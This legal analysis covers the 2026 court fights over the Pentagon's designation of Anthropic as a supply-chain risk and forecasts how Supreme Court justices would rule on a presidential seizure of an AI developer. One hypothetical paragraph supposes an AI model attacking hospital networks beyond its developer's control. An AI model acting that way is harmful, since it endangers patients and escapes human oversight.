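Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin had discounted what the military must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on, but he agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

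### Ample support, said the court in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had shown more deference from the start. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict," as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

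On 25 September the same three-judge panel, all appointed by Republican presidents, upheld the designation two to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, and he had stayed within the statute and the Constitution.

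The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The D.C. Circuit thought the designation came from the company's refusal to accept contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The criticism and the refusal came within the same few days, so which motive a court accepts may depend on how much benefit of the doubt it gives the government.

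Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. She had been on the panel that refused in April to suspend the designation. A judge can defer to the military for a few months and still decide that the law does not support its position.

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," so the government did not need to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Government lawyers had told the D.C. Circuit in early September that Lin's ruling did not help the company there, because the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

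Critics thought the D.C. Circuit had read § 4713 too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority took key parts of its reading from a dictionary, even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of new uncertainty for contractors.

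On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of mid-November the case was still open and the September ruling stood.

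### From customer to owner

Lawyers defending a president's seizure of an AI company would quote Katsas's opinion on every question of fact. In it, two appeals judges accepted an urgent security judgment about a frontier AI developer, during a public quarrel and on a record that Lin considered almost empty.

It would help them much less on the question of power. Congress had passed § 4713, so the judges only had to decide whether the Secretary had used it properly. The designation also left Anthropic in charge of its offices, staff and weights. The government was refusing to buy from the company or to let government contractors use Claude in military work. The Supreme Court has given the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers since *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), but the freedom to reject a supplier, even for a poor reason, does not include a right to take over its business.

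The same difference helps explain the one important claim that Anthropic lost in California. Citing *Youngstown*, the company had argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution authorized Trump to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected the claim because Anthropic had mentioned a few procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he has over federal agencies. Trump was telling his own officials what software to use. An order to take over a private company would be much closer to Truman's, and the company's lawyers would almost certainly argue *Youngstown* in detail.

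Lin also cited *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), which could cause the company more trouble. There the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. The Court distinguished the steel seizure because Truman's lawyers had not claimed any statutory authority. If a seizure order cited a plausible statute, the White House could therefore argue that the company had only a statutory claim. If that statute left the decisive finding to the President, his lawyers would argue that no court could review the finding. The order in the hypothetical cites no statute, so *Dalton* would not protect it.

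### If the justices doubted him

The company might also try to show that the emergency was a pretext, and Roberts has ruled both ways on that issue. A year after the travel ban ruling, he wrote the Court's opinion in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), which concerned a plan to ask every household about citizenship on the census. The Commerce Secretary said he needed the answers to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Roberts and the four liberal justices did not believe him. Lin quoted Roberts's warning in that case that accepting "contrived reasons" would defeat the purpose of judicial review.

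An AI seizure would partly resemble both the census case, which concerned a cabinet secretary running a domestic program, and the travel ban case, which concerned a president's finding about foreigners. The President would sign the order, and a secretary would carry it out against an American company. The Court has held that the President is not an "agency" under the law that requires agencies to explain their decisions, so careful White House lawyers would have him make the findings personally and leave the secretary as little to decide as possible.

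The President's record could still weaken his case, and Trump's remark to TIME about winning the race is only part of that record. If he seized Anthropic, its lawyers would point out that his administration had called Claude a security risk and told the Pentagon to remove it within 180 days. Government lawyers would have trouble explaining why the country now needed to own the company.

Even so, a justice persuaded by all this might well leave it out of the opinion. The Court can rule that the President lacks the power to seize a company without calling him dishonest about China, and colleagues who believe him would find that opinion easier to join.

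## How would Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson vote?

Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson are not certain votes for the AI company. Democratic presidents appointed all three, and they voted against Trump on criminal immunity, tariffs and the firing of a trade commissioner. They may have done so because they object to presidents who act without Congress, or mostly because they object to this president. When Joe Biden was in office, Sotomayor and Kagan voted to let his administration halt evictions and require vaccinations during the pandemic, and all three voted to let it cancel student debt.

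### Sotomayor on fear and deference

At her confirmation hearing in 2009, Sotomayor told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody had found a better framework for presidential power than the three categories from the steel case. She said the President's power is weakest when he goes against an "express or implied act of Congress." The word "implied" would help the company, because Congress has never expressly forbidden the seizure of an AI developer.

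Some of her other answers are less useful than they sound. When asked about *Korematsu*, she said it was wrong and that "a judge should never rule from fear," but a justice who wanted to uphold the seizure could say the same thing.

Her work as an appeals judge is better evidence. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), her panel reviewed a law that let the FBI use national security letters to demand customer records from companies and forbid them to tell anyone about the letters. The panel wrote that judges have a significant obligation to defer to the executive on national security, and it left most of the law in place. But it required the government to go to court to keep a company silent, and to prove that the silence was necessary.

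Sotomayor has deferred less on the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the government invoked state secrets to block testimony about a CIA prison in Poland that the press had already described at length. She joined Justice Gorsuch's dissent, which would have let the case continue. In *Trump v. J.G.G.* (2025), Trump had used the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to a gang. The majority ruled for him on where and how the men had to sue. In a dissent that Kagan and Jackson joined, Sotomayor pointed out that the country was not at war with Venezuela and that a gang is not a foreign nation. She would probably ask similar questions about China if a president took an AI company under the statute for times when "war is imminent."

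Senators worried in 2009 that Sotomayor cared too little about property rights. Her panel had ruled against a New York landowner named Didden, who said a private developer had demanded $800,000 or half of his pharmacy project. He refused, and two days later the village moved to take his land. Sotomayor told the committee that he had lost because he sued too late. An AI company that spent months bargaining with the White House over equity might face the same objection, but the company in the hypothetical sues on the day of the seizure.

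### Kagan's case for a strong president

Kagan has written more in favor of presidential power than the other two. *Presidential Administration* (Kagan, 2001), which she wrote soon after working in Bill Clinton's White House, defended how he had run the federal agencies. Clinton faced a hostile Congress for most of his time in office, so he pursued his policies on health care, tobacco and guns through the agencies. He sent their heads formal directives and announced the results as his own. Kagan thought this made government more effective and easier for voters to hold to account.

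Kagan was enthusiastic about presidential control of administration, but she made a limited legal argument for it. She argued that when Congress gives a decision to an executive official, courts should usually assume that the President may tell the official how to make it. She based this on how to read statutes and declined to argue that the Constitution puts all administration under the President. She also accepted that Congress could shield officials from him, and she kept to that view in 2026, when she joined the dissent in the FTC case.

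Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, objected that this argument let Kagan bypass the constitutional objections to a president usurping power. The complaint is reasonable for agencies, where a statute nearly always gives some official some discretion, but it has little force in a seizure case. If Congress had let the Commerce Secretary take over data centers, Kagan's argument would let the President order the Secretary to do so. Without such a law, the Secretary has no discretion for the President to direct. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Nominee Elena Kagan* (2010) discussed her article alongside *Youngstown* and the cases on appointing and removing officials, but the article concerns only the President's control of officials.

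The article also contains little about foreign threats. SCOTUSblog (2010), which covers the Court, found nothing in it to show where Kagan stood on national security. Some people on the left were more worried by her 2009 hearing to become Solicitor General, the government's chief advocate before the Court, where she agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the military may hold enemy forces without trial. As Solicitor General, she also argued *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court deferred to the government and upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills. Sotomayor was one of three dissenters.

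At her 2010 confirmation hearing, Kagan told the Senate Judiciary Committee that her office had defended detention under the law that authorized military force after the September 11 attacks, and had "never argued that Article 2 alone would provide such authority." That kept the government in Justice Robert Jackson's first category. She said that presidents may act against Congress only in cases that are "few and far between," and gave the example of a law abolishing the pardon power. She also accepted a senator's example of a law making somebody else commander in chief. Running a software company is not similar to either of the powers those laws would take away.

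She told the senators that it is generally good when Congress and the President settle their disputes without judges, but that courts sometimes have to stop one from taking the other's authority. She would have a reason not to wait for a settlement here, because the company could lose its trade secrets while the politicians negotiated.

### Jackson and the White House counsel

Jackson's best-known opinion on presidential power dates from November 2019, when she was a district judge in Washington. A House committee had subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, to testify about whether Trump had obstructed an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Justice Department claimed that a president's senior aides have absolute immunity from such subpoenas. Jackson wrote that "Presidents are not kings" and ruled that McGahn had to appear, although he could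 still decline to answer particular questions if a valid privilege applied. The two sides settled in 2021 before any higher court decided whether the immunity existed.

Another part of the opinion would matter more than that line in a seizure case. The Justice Department relied on a series of its own memos going back to 1971. Jackson thought the memos cited each other more than they cited law, and that the claimed immunity had survived through "the force of sheer repetition." That suggests she would give very little weight to a Justice Department memo approving a seizure, even if the department had repeated its argument for decades.

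Jackson has gone further than Sotomayor and Kagan in seeking to limit presidential power. In July 2025 the Court let Trump's order for large cuts to the federal workforce proceed while a lawsuit continued. Sotomayor agreed, because the order told agencies to follow the law and their actual plans were not yet before the Court. Jackson dissented alone. She argued that Congress creates the agencies, and that for a century presidents who wanted to reorganize the government had first obtained Congress's permission. She could make nearly the same argument about a president who seized a company without Congress.

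Jackson's method of reading statutes would probably help the company too. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's tariff case, she relied on the House and Senate committee reports behind IEEPA and its predecessor, a kind of source most of her colleagues avoid. She concluded that Congress had meant to let presidents freeze and control foreign property, and noted that IEEPA leaves out the older law's power to take ownership of it. The government could reply that none of those reports discusses AI models. But Jackson looks for Congress's purpose, and committees writing about foreign assets were not trying to authorize the takeover of an American company.

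### Evictions, vaccines and student loans

Gorsuch also voted against the tariffs, but in a separate opinion he accused the three of inconsistency, and he had several earlier votes to cite. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords across much of the country from evicting tenants, relying on a law that allowed rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. Sotomayor and Kagan joined Justice Breyer's dissent in favor of the agency. In 2022 they wrote with him that a workplace safety law allowed a vaccine-or-test rule covering 84 million people. In 2023 Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, argued that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency let Biden cancel $430 billion of debt.

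In each case they stressed how broad the statute was. IEEPA is also broad and explicitly about emergencies, yet in 2026 they read it narrowly. Gorsuch suspected that they had quietly adopted the major questions doctrine, the rule that the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political importance. Kagan denied this and said she had used her usual method of reading the text in context, with some common sense about what Congress normally delegates. She added that this method will not consistently favor or disfavor the executive.

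Gorsuch's summary makes the eviction dissent sound bolder than it was. The case reached the Court as an emergency request, and Breyer argued mainly that it was far from clear the CDC lacked the power. Still, Sotomayor and Kagan joined his dissent even though the eviction ban took away landlords' control over who lived in their buildings, so they have accepted a serious burden on private property in an emergency.

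None of those dissents upheld a power without a statute. Biden's lawyers did not claim that the Constitution let him cancel student debt on his own authority. The justices disagreed about how much power Congress had delegated. In the tariff case, Kagan wrote that "needless to say, without statutory authority, the President's tariffs cannot stand." The order in the hypothetical cites no statute, so there is no text to give the generous reading that Gorsuch complained about.

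That would change if the President also relied on a statute. All three would probably reject IEEPA as authority for the seizure. Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in its main provision and concluded that 98 let a president restrict or control foreign commerce, while tariffs did not fit. Taking over a domestic company would not fit either. She also objected that reading IEEPA to cover tariffs would let a president escape every limit in the tariff laws just by identifying a foreign threat. Reading it to cover seizures would likewise let him ignore § 3816, the 1948 law on seizing plants for military orders, which requires that a company first refuse an order and that the government pay rent.

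### A dangerous model, or a Democratic president

Suppose the President justifies the seizure by citing public safety instead of the AI race with China. An AI model has broken into hospital networks, the developer cannot say whether it still controls the model, and federal agents seize the data centers that night. All three justices would find this justification more sympathetic than that race. The situation resembles the pandemic cases, in which Sotomayor and Kagan stressed the scale of the crisis and the expertise of the agencies.

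But the pandemic agencies already had laws about disease and safe workplaces, and Congress has not passed an equivalent law for AI. The government might try the CDC's law if the model could help someone design a virus. Sotomayor and Kagan once read that law broadly, but the majority read it more narrowly, to cover measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and lower courts have to follow the majority. If Congress enacted the proposed power to shut down dangerous AI systems, the three justices would probably read it broadly. They might let officials hold a copy of the model weights to prevent a restart. They would find it much harder to read a shutdown law as permission to run the company.

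They would also find it harder to condemn an emergency seizure that lasted a few days than one with no end date. They might well refuse to order the immediate return of a model that was still attacking hospitals, then rule later that the President had no power to keep it.

In the tariff case, Gorsuch warned that if Trump won, a future Democratic president could put tariffs on gas-fueled cars to fight climate change, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. A similar concern should discourage the Democratic appointees from approving a seizure by Trump, but it doesn't show how they would treat one by a Democratic successor.

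The best evidence that Sotomayor and Kagan would vote against a Democratic president is *Noel Canning*, in which both voted against Obama, who had appointed them. But that decision was unanimous, so their votes did not change the outcome. In the eviction, vaccine and student loan cases, where the Court divided, they sided with the Democratic administration every time. Jackson joined the Court only in 2022, so she has a shorter record to judge by. A Democratic president with a plausible statute and a frightening incident might well win all three votes. Without a statute, that president would probably still lose all three, though this is less certain than it would be for Trump.

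### How firm the three votes are

If Trump issued the order in the hypothetical, Jackson would be the justice most likely to vote against it, at roughly 98 percent. The strongest evidence against that estimate is a ruling she made in his favor two months before she ruled against him in the McGahn case. She dismissed environmental groups' challenge to his administration's waiver of more than two dozen laws to build a border barrier in New Mexico. But Congress had expressly authorized such waivers and sharply limited lawsuits over them.

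Sotomayor is nearly as certain to vote against the seizure, at about 97 percent. The doubt comes from her dissent in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Eight justices held that the government takes property when it makes raisin growers hand over part of their crop, but she disagreed because the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds. Truman let the steel companies' shareholders keep their dividends, and a president who did the same for an AI company's shareholders could cite her dissent. It might help him argue about compensation, but it would not help him show that he had the power to act, because the raisin program rested on a 1937 statute.

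Kagan's vote against the seizure is a little less certain, at about 95 percent. She told the Senate that successful defiance of Congress was "few and far between," but five years later she joined the passport ruling in *Zivotofsky*, which let a president disregard a statute. Sotomayor joined it too, but Kagan had also spent a year defending the government's security claims in court and has always seen more good in an energetic president. If the White House could describe the seizure as part of an agreement with Beijing on limiting AI, or find a statute that came close to covering it, it would have a better chance of persuading her than Sotomayor or Jackson.

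## How would Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett vote?

If Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson vote for the AI company, it needs two more votes. These would most likely come from Chief Justice Roberts, Justice Gorsuch and Justice Barrett, who joined those three in ruling against Trump's tariffs. To win, the President would need at least two of them, along with Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh.

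The tariff vote is weaker evidence than it looks because the government had conceded the question of inherent power, so none of the three had to decide what a president can do without a statute. Their speeches, articles and separate opinions are a better guide, though an uneven one, since Roberts has discussed the steel case many times and Barrett has written almost nothing about inherent power.

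### The justice Roberts admires

At Roberts's confirmation hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy asked him about a Justice Department memo claiming that a president fighting a war could ignore the federal ban on torture. According to the transcript in Frontline's *Testimony of Judge John Roberts, Senate Judiciary Committee, Sept. 13, 2005*, Roberts answered that no one is above the law, including the president, and that Jackson's three categories are the way to analyze such a conflict. When Leahy asked if *Youngstown* was settled law, Roberts said its approach had guided the Court since the 1950s. He also agreed that Congress can make rules that impinge on the president's command of the military.

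Government lawyers could cite one of Roberts's answers at his 2005 confirmation hearing. He said a court would first ask whether Congress "specifically intended to address" the President's exercise of authority, and Congress has never specifically addressed the takeover of an AI developer. But he was talking about torture, which Congress had banned outright. Three years later, in *Medellín*, he inferred a refusal of presidential authority from much less than an explicit ban.

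Roberts told Leahy that he admired Jackson, partly because Jackson had changed his perspective when he went from Attorney General to justice. Roberts said Jackson understood on the Court that "he was not the president's lawyer."

Roberts had also been a lawyer for presidents. He was a special assistant to Ronald Reagan's first attorney general, then worked in the White House counsel's office, and later argued cases for George H. W. Bush's administration. When Senator Edward Kennedy pressed him about his old memos on the Voting Rights Act, he replied that he had been doing his best to support the administration's views, according to *Day three complete transcript Part 2* (2005). That is probably true, though it was also a convenient answer for a nominee, so his work for Reagan is weak evidence of how he would vote on a seizure.

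Roberts also has a personal link to the steel case. He clerked for William Rehnquist, who was clerking for Jackson when the Court ruled against Truman. Rehnquist wrote *Dames & Moore* in 1981, while Roberts was working for him. Government lawyers defending a seizure would rely on that decision more than almost any other, but Roberts's tie to Rehnquist is unlikely to help them. In the tariff case, Roberts called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow" and added a footnote collecting the passages in which Rehnquist had said so himself.

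### Control over officials, but not over Congress's work

As Chief Justice, Roberts has done much to strengthen the presidency. Delahunty and Yoo, in *The Presidential Immunity Decision*, call his 2024 immunity opinion one of the most resounding defenses of executive power in the Court's history. Critics agree that it went far, and *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) argues that he cited the steel case a dozen times while reversing Jackson's reasoning. Jackson had warned that a president fills "the public eye and ear" and can use that attention to overwhelm the institutions meant to check him. Roberts treated the same "bully pulpit" as a reason to shield presidents' speech from prosecution.

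The essay also warns that the Trump administration seems to be moving toward a bolder reading of the immunity ruling, under which no court could review a president's orders about carrying out the law. A White House could use that argument to defend a seizure. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* concludes that courts could not accept it without repudiating *Youngstown*, which Roberts clearly did not intend to do.

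Early in the immunity opinion, *Trump v. United States* (reprinted in edited form in Barnett and Blackman 2024), Roberts quoted Jackson's advice not to confuse "the issue of a power's validity with the cause it is invoked to promote." A lawyer for the AI company could feature that quotation prominently in the brief to argue that winning a race with China is a cause and doesn't establish the president's power to seize the company.

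Roberts quoted Jackson again in the tariff case. The government had argued that courts should read emergency laws generously, and Roberts replied in the Supreme Court's opinion with Jackson's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." He noted that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA were still in effect, including the first, declared more than 40 years earlier during the Iranian hostage crisis. He was also bothered that the government considered such declarations unreviewable, which meant that Congress could end one against a president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. A president who seized a company on his own authority would leave Congress in much the same position, since he could veto any bill ordering him to give it back.

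These opinions are more consistent than they appear. Roberts wants the President to control the people who carry out federal law, but he has been much less willing to let a president make law or ignore it. He took that position even in foreign affairs, in his *Zivotofsky* dissent.

### Asking Roberts for less

Government lawyers would be unwise to offer Roberts a broad theory of inherent presidential power, because he often looks for a way to decide less than the parties want. In 2012 he rejected the Obama administration's main argument for requiring people to buy health insurance, then upheld the requirement as a tax. In 2022 he was the only justice who wanted to uphold Mississippi's abortion law without completely overruling *Roe v. Wade*.

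The government would do better to argue that Roberts needn't decide the question of power at all, and it could draw on his own property opinions to do so. He wrote the Court's opinion for the raisin growers in *Horne*, and in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) he let owners go straight to federal court when a local government takes their property without paying. But he also wrote in *Knick* that courts have no reason to block a taking if the owner can get fair compensation afterward. The government would argue that the AI company can sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, and that the justices should let the seizure stand in the meantime.

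The company has a good answer, because *Knick* concerned what the Constitution requires when a government takes property it has the power to take. The company says the President has no such power, and paying compensation would not give it to him. Truman's lawyers also argued that the steel companies could wait for damages. Justice Black replied that earlier cases made it doubtful the companies could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and that the harm to a running business would be very hard to measure. The value of secret model weights would be even harder to measure.

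Roberts's caution would more likely shape the opinion than the result. If he is in the majority, he assigns the opinion, and he would probably write it himself in a case this important. He could rule as narrowly as Burton and Clark did in 1952. Some of the other justices would find a narrow opinion easier to join. It would also give a president less to defy, which Roberts would care about if the White House had hinted that it might not obey.

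Roberts is about 94 percent likely to vote against the order in the hypothetical. An actual attack on the United States would do more than anything else to change that. In the tariff opinion, he set aside the question of what inherent authority a president has in wartime. If Chinese forces had struck first, Congress could not meet, and the order expired after a few weeks, he could uphold the order and still say that *Youngstown* was right.

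### Gorsuch on rule by decree

Gorsuch has written the harshest criticism of emergency government by any current justice. In March 2020 federal officials began issuing the Title 42 orders, which sharply restricted immigration on the ground that it would spread COVID-19. Two years later, officials decided the orders were no longer necessary. A group of states sued to keep the orders in place because they worried about the number of people crossing the border. In December 2022 the Supreme Court let the orders stand while it considered the states' request. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Jackson, and pointed out that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis."

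When *Arizona v. Mayorkas* ended in May 2023, Gorsuch (2023) added an eight-page statement about the whole pandemic. He wrote that Americans may have experienced the greatest intrusions on civil liberties in the country's peacetime history. Officials had closed churches and businesses, banned evictions and ordered vaccinations, while legislatures, he said, too often "fell silent." He thought that frightened people need little pressure to give up the requirement that their representatives make the laws.

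Much of this would apply to the seizure of an AI company, especially his complaint about using a decree meant for one crisis to deal with another. If the President had been arguing with the company over contract terms, the company's lawyers would say he was using the race with China as an excuse to settle that dispute.

Gorsuch has since voted against the central economic policy of the president who appointed him, which makes it less plausible that his 2023 statement was mainly an objection to the policies it criticized. Some readers took it that way at the time. The ABA Journal quoted the law professor Stephen Vladeck, who called the statement "a remarkable jeremiad against COVID mitigation policies." That suspicion was fair then, because most of Gorsuch's examples were measures that conservatives disliked.

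The government could also quote the statement, in which Gorsuch accepted that "decisive executive action is sometimes necessary and appropriate." He warned against "rule by indefinite emergency edict," which describes the open-ended order in the hypothetical well. An order lasting ten days would be harder to describe that way.

Gorsuch's 2024 book, *Over Ruled*, written with his former law clerk Janie Nitze, is less useful to the company than its title suggests. It tells stories of ordinary people caught by laws they could hardly have known about, including a fisherman prosecuted over undersized fish and a magician who needed a federal license for his rabbit. A frontier AI developer with a large legal department is in a different position. The book's main complaint is also that America has too much law, whereas the company would be objecting that the President acted without legal authority.

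### Seized forks and seized papers

Several of the best examples in Gorsuch's tariff concurrence are about seizures. In *Kirk v. Nowill* (1786), an English cutlers' company took forks from one of its members because it considered the forks badly made. Parliament had given the company broad power to regulate its members, but the court held that the company needed an express grant to take their goods. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), the King's ministers had sent men to seize a writer's papers. Lord Camden ruled that the law behind such an act should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant," and he found no such law. He also refused to accept necessity of state as a substitute for one.

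Gorsuch cites an 1841 English case in which a mine's manager had borrowed money on the owners' credit to deal with a sudden crisis. The court held that he had no authority to do so, even in an emergency. Gorsuch compares Congress to the owners and executive officials to the manager.

Gorsuch had made a related argument in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the Attorney General decide whether and how a new registration law applied to about half a million people who had committed sex offenses before it passed. The Court upheld the law, but in a dissent that Roberts and Thomas joined, Gorsuch wrote that Congress had unlawfully given a prosecutor the power to write criminal law. It would be very odd for a justice who thinks Congress may not give away its lawmaking power to let a president take that power without Congress's approval.

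However, these cases all concern power that Congress delegated. In the tariff case, Gorsuch wrote that the major questions doctrine does not apply when a president uses only his own Article II powers. He added that the Vesting Clause may give presidents some "residual" powers in foreign affairs, citing Prakash and Ramsey's article for that view and another article against it. A White House lawyer trying to persuade Gorsuch might therefore drop every weak statutory claim and argue that seizing an AI developer is an exercise of the President's own power to protect the country from a foreign rival, so Congress did not need to authorize it clearly, or at all.

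This is probably the President's best argument for Gorsuch's vote, but Gorsuch answered most of it a few pages later. Kavanaugh argued in dissent that courts should relax the doctrine whenever a president uses a statute to influence other countries. Gorsuch objected that a foreign policy purpose is not enough. He asked whether the Constitution itself gives the President the power he is using, citing command of the armed forces and treaty negotiation as examples. A president who takes over an American company because of China has a foreign purpose, but he is using a power over domestic property.

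Gorsuch also relies on property rights in cases that other judges treat mostly as privacy cases. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), about police access to cell phone location records, he wrote in an opinion no other justice joined that people can keep property rights in data they leave with someone else, as they do in a car when they hand the keys to a valet. AI developers often store model weights in data centers that belong to other firms. Government lawyers would have a hard time persuading Gorsuch that copying a file from a rented server takes nothing from the company.

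Two parts of Gorsuch's record suggest he might side with the president. He worked in George W. Bush's Justice Department in 2005 and 2006, where he helped defend the administration's detention policies. He also dissented when the Court kept Trump from sending the National Guard to Chicago. The dissent is more recent, but it is limited evidence because Trump was relying on a statute, and Gorsuch objected partly that the majority was deciding questions the two sides had not properly argued. Given that objection, the AI company should brief every issue, including the ones the government concedes.

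There is about a 92 percent chance that Gorsuch would vote against the seizure. He would be most likely to change his mind if Congress authorized military force against China. In his view, the Court could allow the detention in *Hamdi* because Congress had authorized force, which allowed the President to draw on his powers as commander in chief. If Congress did the same here, the government could argue that the company's models are military equipment and that the seizure is an ordinary incident of war. Gorsuch might still reject that argument because the developer is not an enemy, but he would have to take it seriously.

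### Barrett on who declares the emergency

Barrett's most relevant work is *Suspension and Delegation* (2014), an article she wrote as a law professor. It examines who may suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to make the government justify the detention to a judge. The Constitution allows a suspension only when public safety may require it during a rebellion or invasion. During a suspension, the executive can hold people indefinitely on suspicion.

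Most scholars already agreed that only Congress can suspend the writ of habeas corpus, although Abraham Lincoln did it alone in 1861. Barrett went further, arguing that Congress must decide for itself that a rebellion or invasion exists before it lets the President judge whether public safety requires suspension. Her argument would rule out the law that Franklin Roosevelt's administration used to suspend habeas corpus in Hawaii after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress had passed that law 41 years earlier and left it to the President to decide when an invasion had happened. By her standard, six of the seven suspension laws Congress has passed were unconstitutional.

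Barrett's reasons matter more here than her conclusion, because a company's lawyers could apply each of them almost unchanged to the seizure of an AI developer. She wrote that the President is the first to respond to an attack and will naturally want to use every tool he has, even when acting in good faith. Members of Congress are further from the fight, so giving them the decision "creates an opportunity for cooler heads to prevail." They also have to compromise to pass anything, which tends to narrow the power they grant, while a president has little reason to limit himself.

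She also considered the objection that a commander in chief needs to act fast. She agreed that suspension looks a little like a military decision. But the Constitution divides military decisions between the President and Congress, and in her view this one belongs to Congress because it affects civil liberties at home.

When Barrett was nominated in 2020, The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog mostly by law professors, found in her article "Suspension and Delegation" a skepticism of executive power that is uncommon among Republican nominees. The blog's *Amy Coney Barrett's "Suspension and Delegation" Revisited* (2025) noted that the article became relevant again in May 2025, when Trump and his adviser Stephen Miller said the administration was looking at suspending habeas corpus. *The Suspension Clause*, an essay Barrett wrote with Neal Katyal, a liberal who later argued the tariff case against Trump,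 defends the same limits on suspension as a protection for liberty.

Jackson wrote in the 1952 steel case that the Framers provided no emergency powers except the power to suspend habeas corpus, a passage that *Emergency Powers and Youngstown* (2025) singles out. If that is the Constitution's only emergency power, and Barrett's article is right that it belongs to Congress, then the text gives the President none. Barrett has not drawn that conclusion in print, and a careful justice might not, because the Suspension Clause sits in the part of the Constitution about Congress and has centuries of English history behind it, while no clause deals in the same way with a president who takes a factory or a data center.

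### What Barrett has not written

Government lawyers would cite a footnote in Barrett's article, where she concedes that in extreme circumstances a president might be justified in detaining suspects without a suspension of habeas corpus. They could also cite *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), which arose from the war with Mexico. An American officer had forced a trader to bring his wagons along with the army, and the trader lost his goods. The Supreme Court accepted that an officer may take private property when the danger is immediate and leaves no time to wait.

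This is a respectable argument to make to an originalist, but it does not show that the President has authority to seize the company. In *Mitchell*, the Court upheld a verdict against the officer because the danger had not been urgent enough. Barrett's footnote also says that a president in that position, if sued for damages, would have to plead necessity or rely on a later law protecting him. He could not claim "that he had violated no law." The AI company would be asking a judge to stop an ongoing seizure, so the judge would have to decide whether the President has the authority for it, which an excuse for breaking the law would not give him. A technology race that has already lasted for years is also a poor example of a danger that leaves no time to ask Congress.

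Barrett has said very little about inherent presidential power. At her confirmation hearing, she would not even say whether a president could postpone an election on his own. Her 2025 book, *Listening to the Law*, is mostly about how the Court works and how she reads legal texts. In it, she contrasts King Solomon, who could rely on his own wisdom, with a modern judge, who has to apply rules that other people made. That attitude should make her less likely to uphold a seizure just because she is worried about China, but it doesn't show what she thinks the rule on inherent power is.

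Barrett has probably come closest to addressing this question in her separate opinion in the immunity case. She agreed that Congress cannot punish a president for using powers that belong to him alone. But she said more clearly than Roberts did that Congress shares authority over many government functions and can sometimes regulate a president's official acts, even through criminal law. She is therefore unlikely to think that the seizure laws are beyond Congress's power.

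### The suitcase and the appropriation

Barrett is easier to persuade when a president relies on a statute. She and Gorsuch argued at length in the tariff case over how clear that statute must be. Gorsuch wants Congress to authorize any extraordinary power explicitly. Barrett reads the major questions doctrine as ordinary attention to context, and thinks "less obvious" clues can be enough. If the Constitution lets Congress give the executive a power, she asked, "who are we to get in the way?" A student commentary, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, suggests Barrett's approach could allow presidents more power in later cases where a statute is ambiguous.

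Barrett illustrated her method in the student loan case with a babysitter. A parent gives the babysitter a credit card and instructions to make sure the children have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. Barrett thought most people would say the babysitter had gone too far, even though the trip was fun. But the answer might change if the parent had pointed out where the suitcases were or mentioned budgeting a large sum for the weekend.

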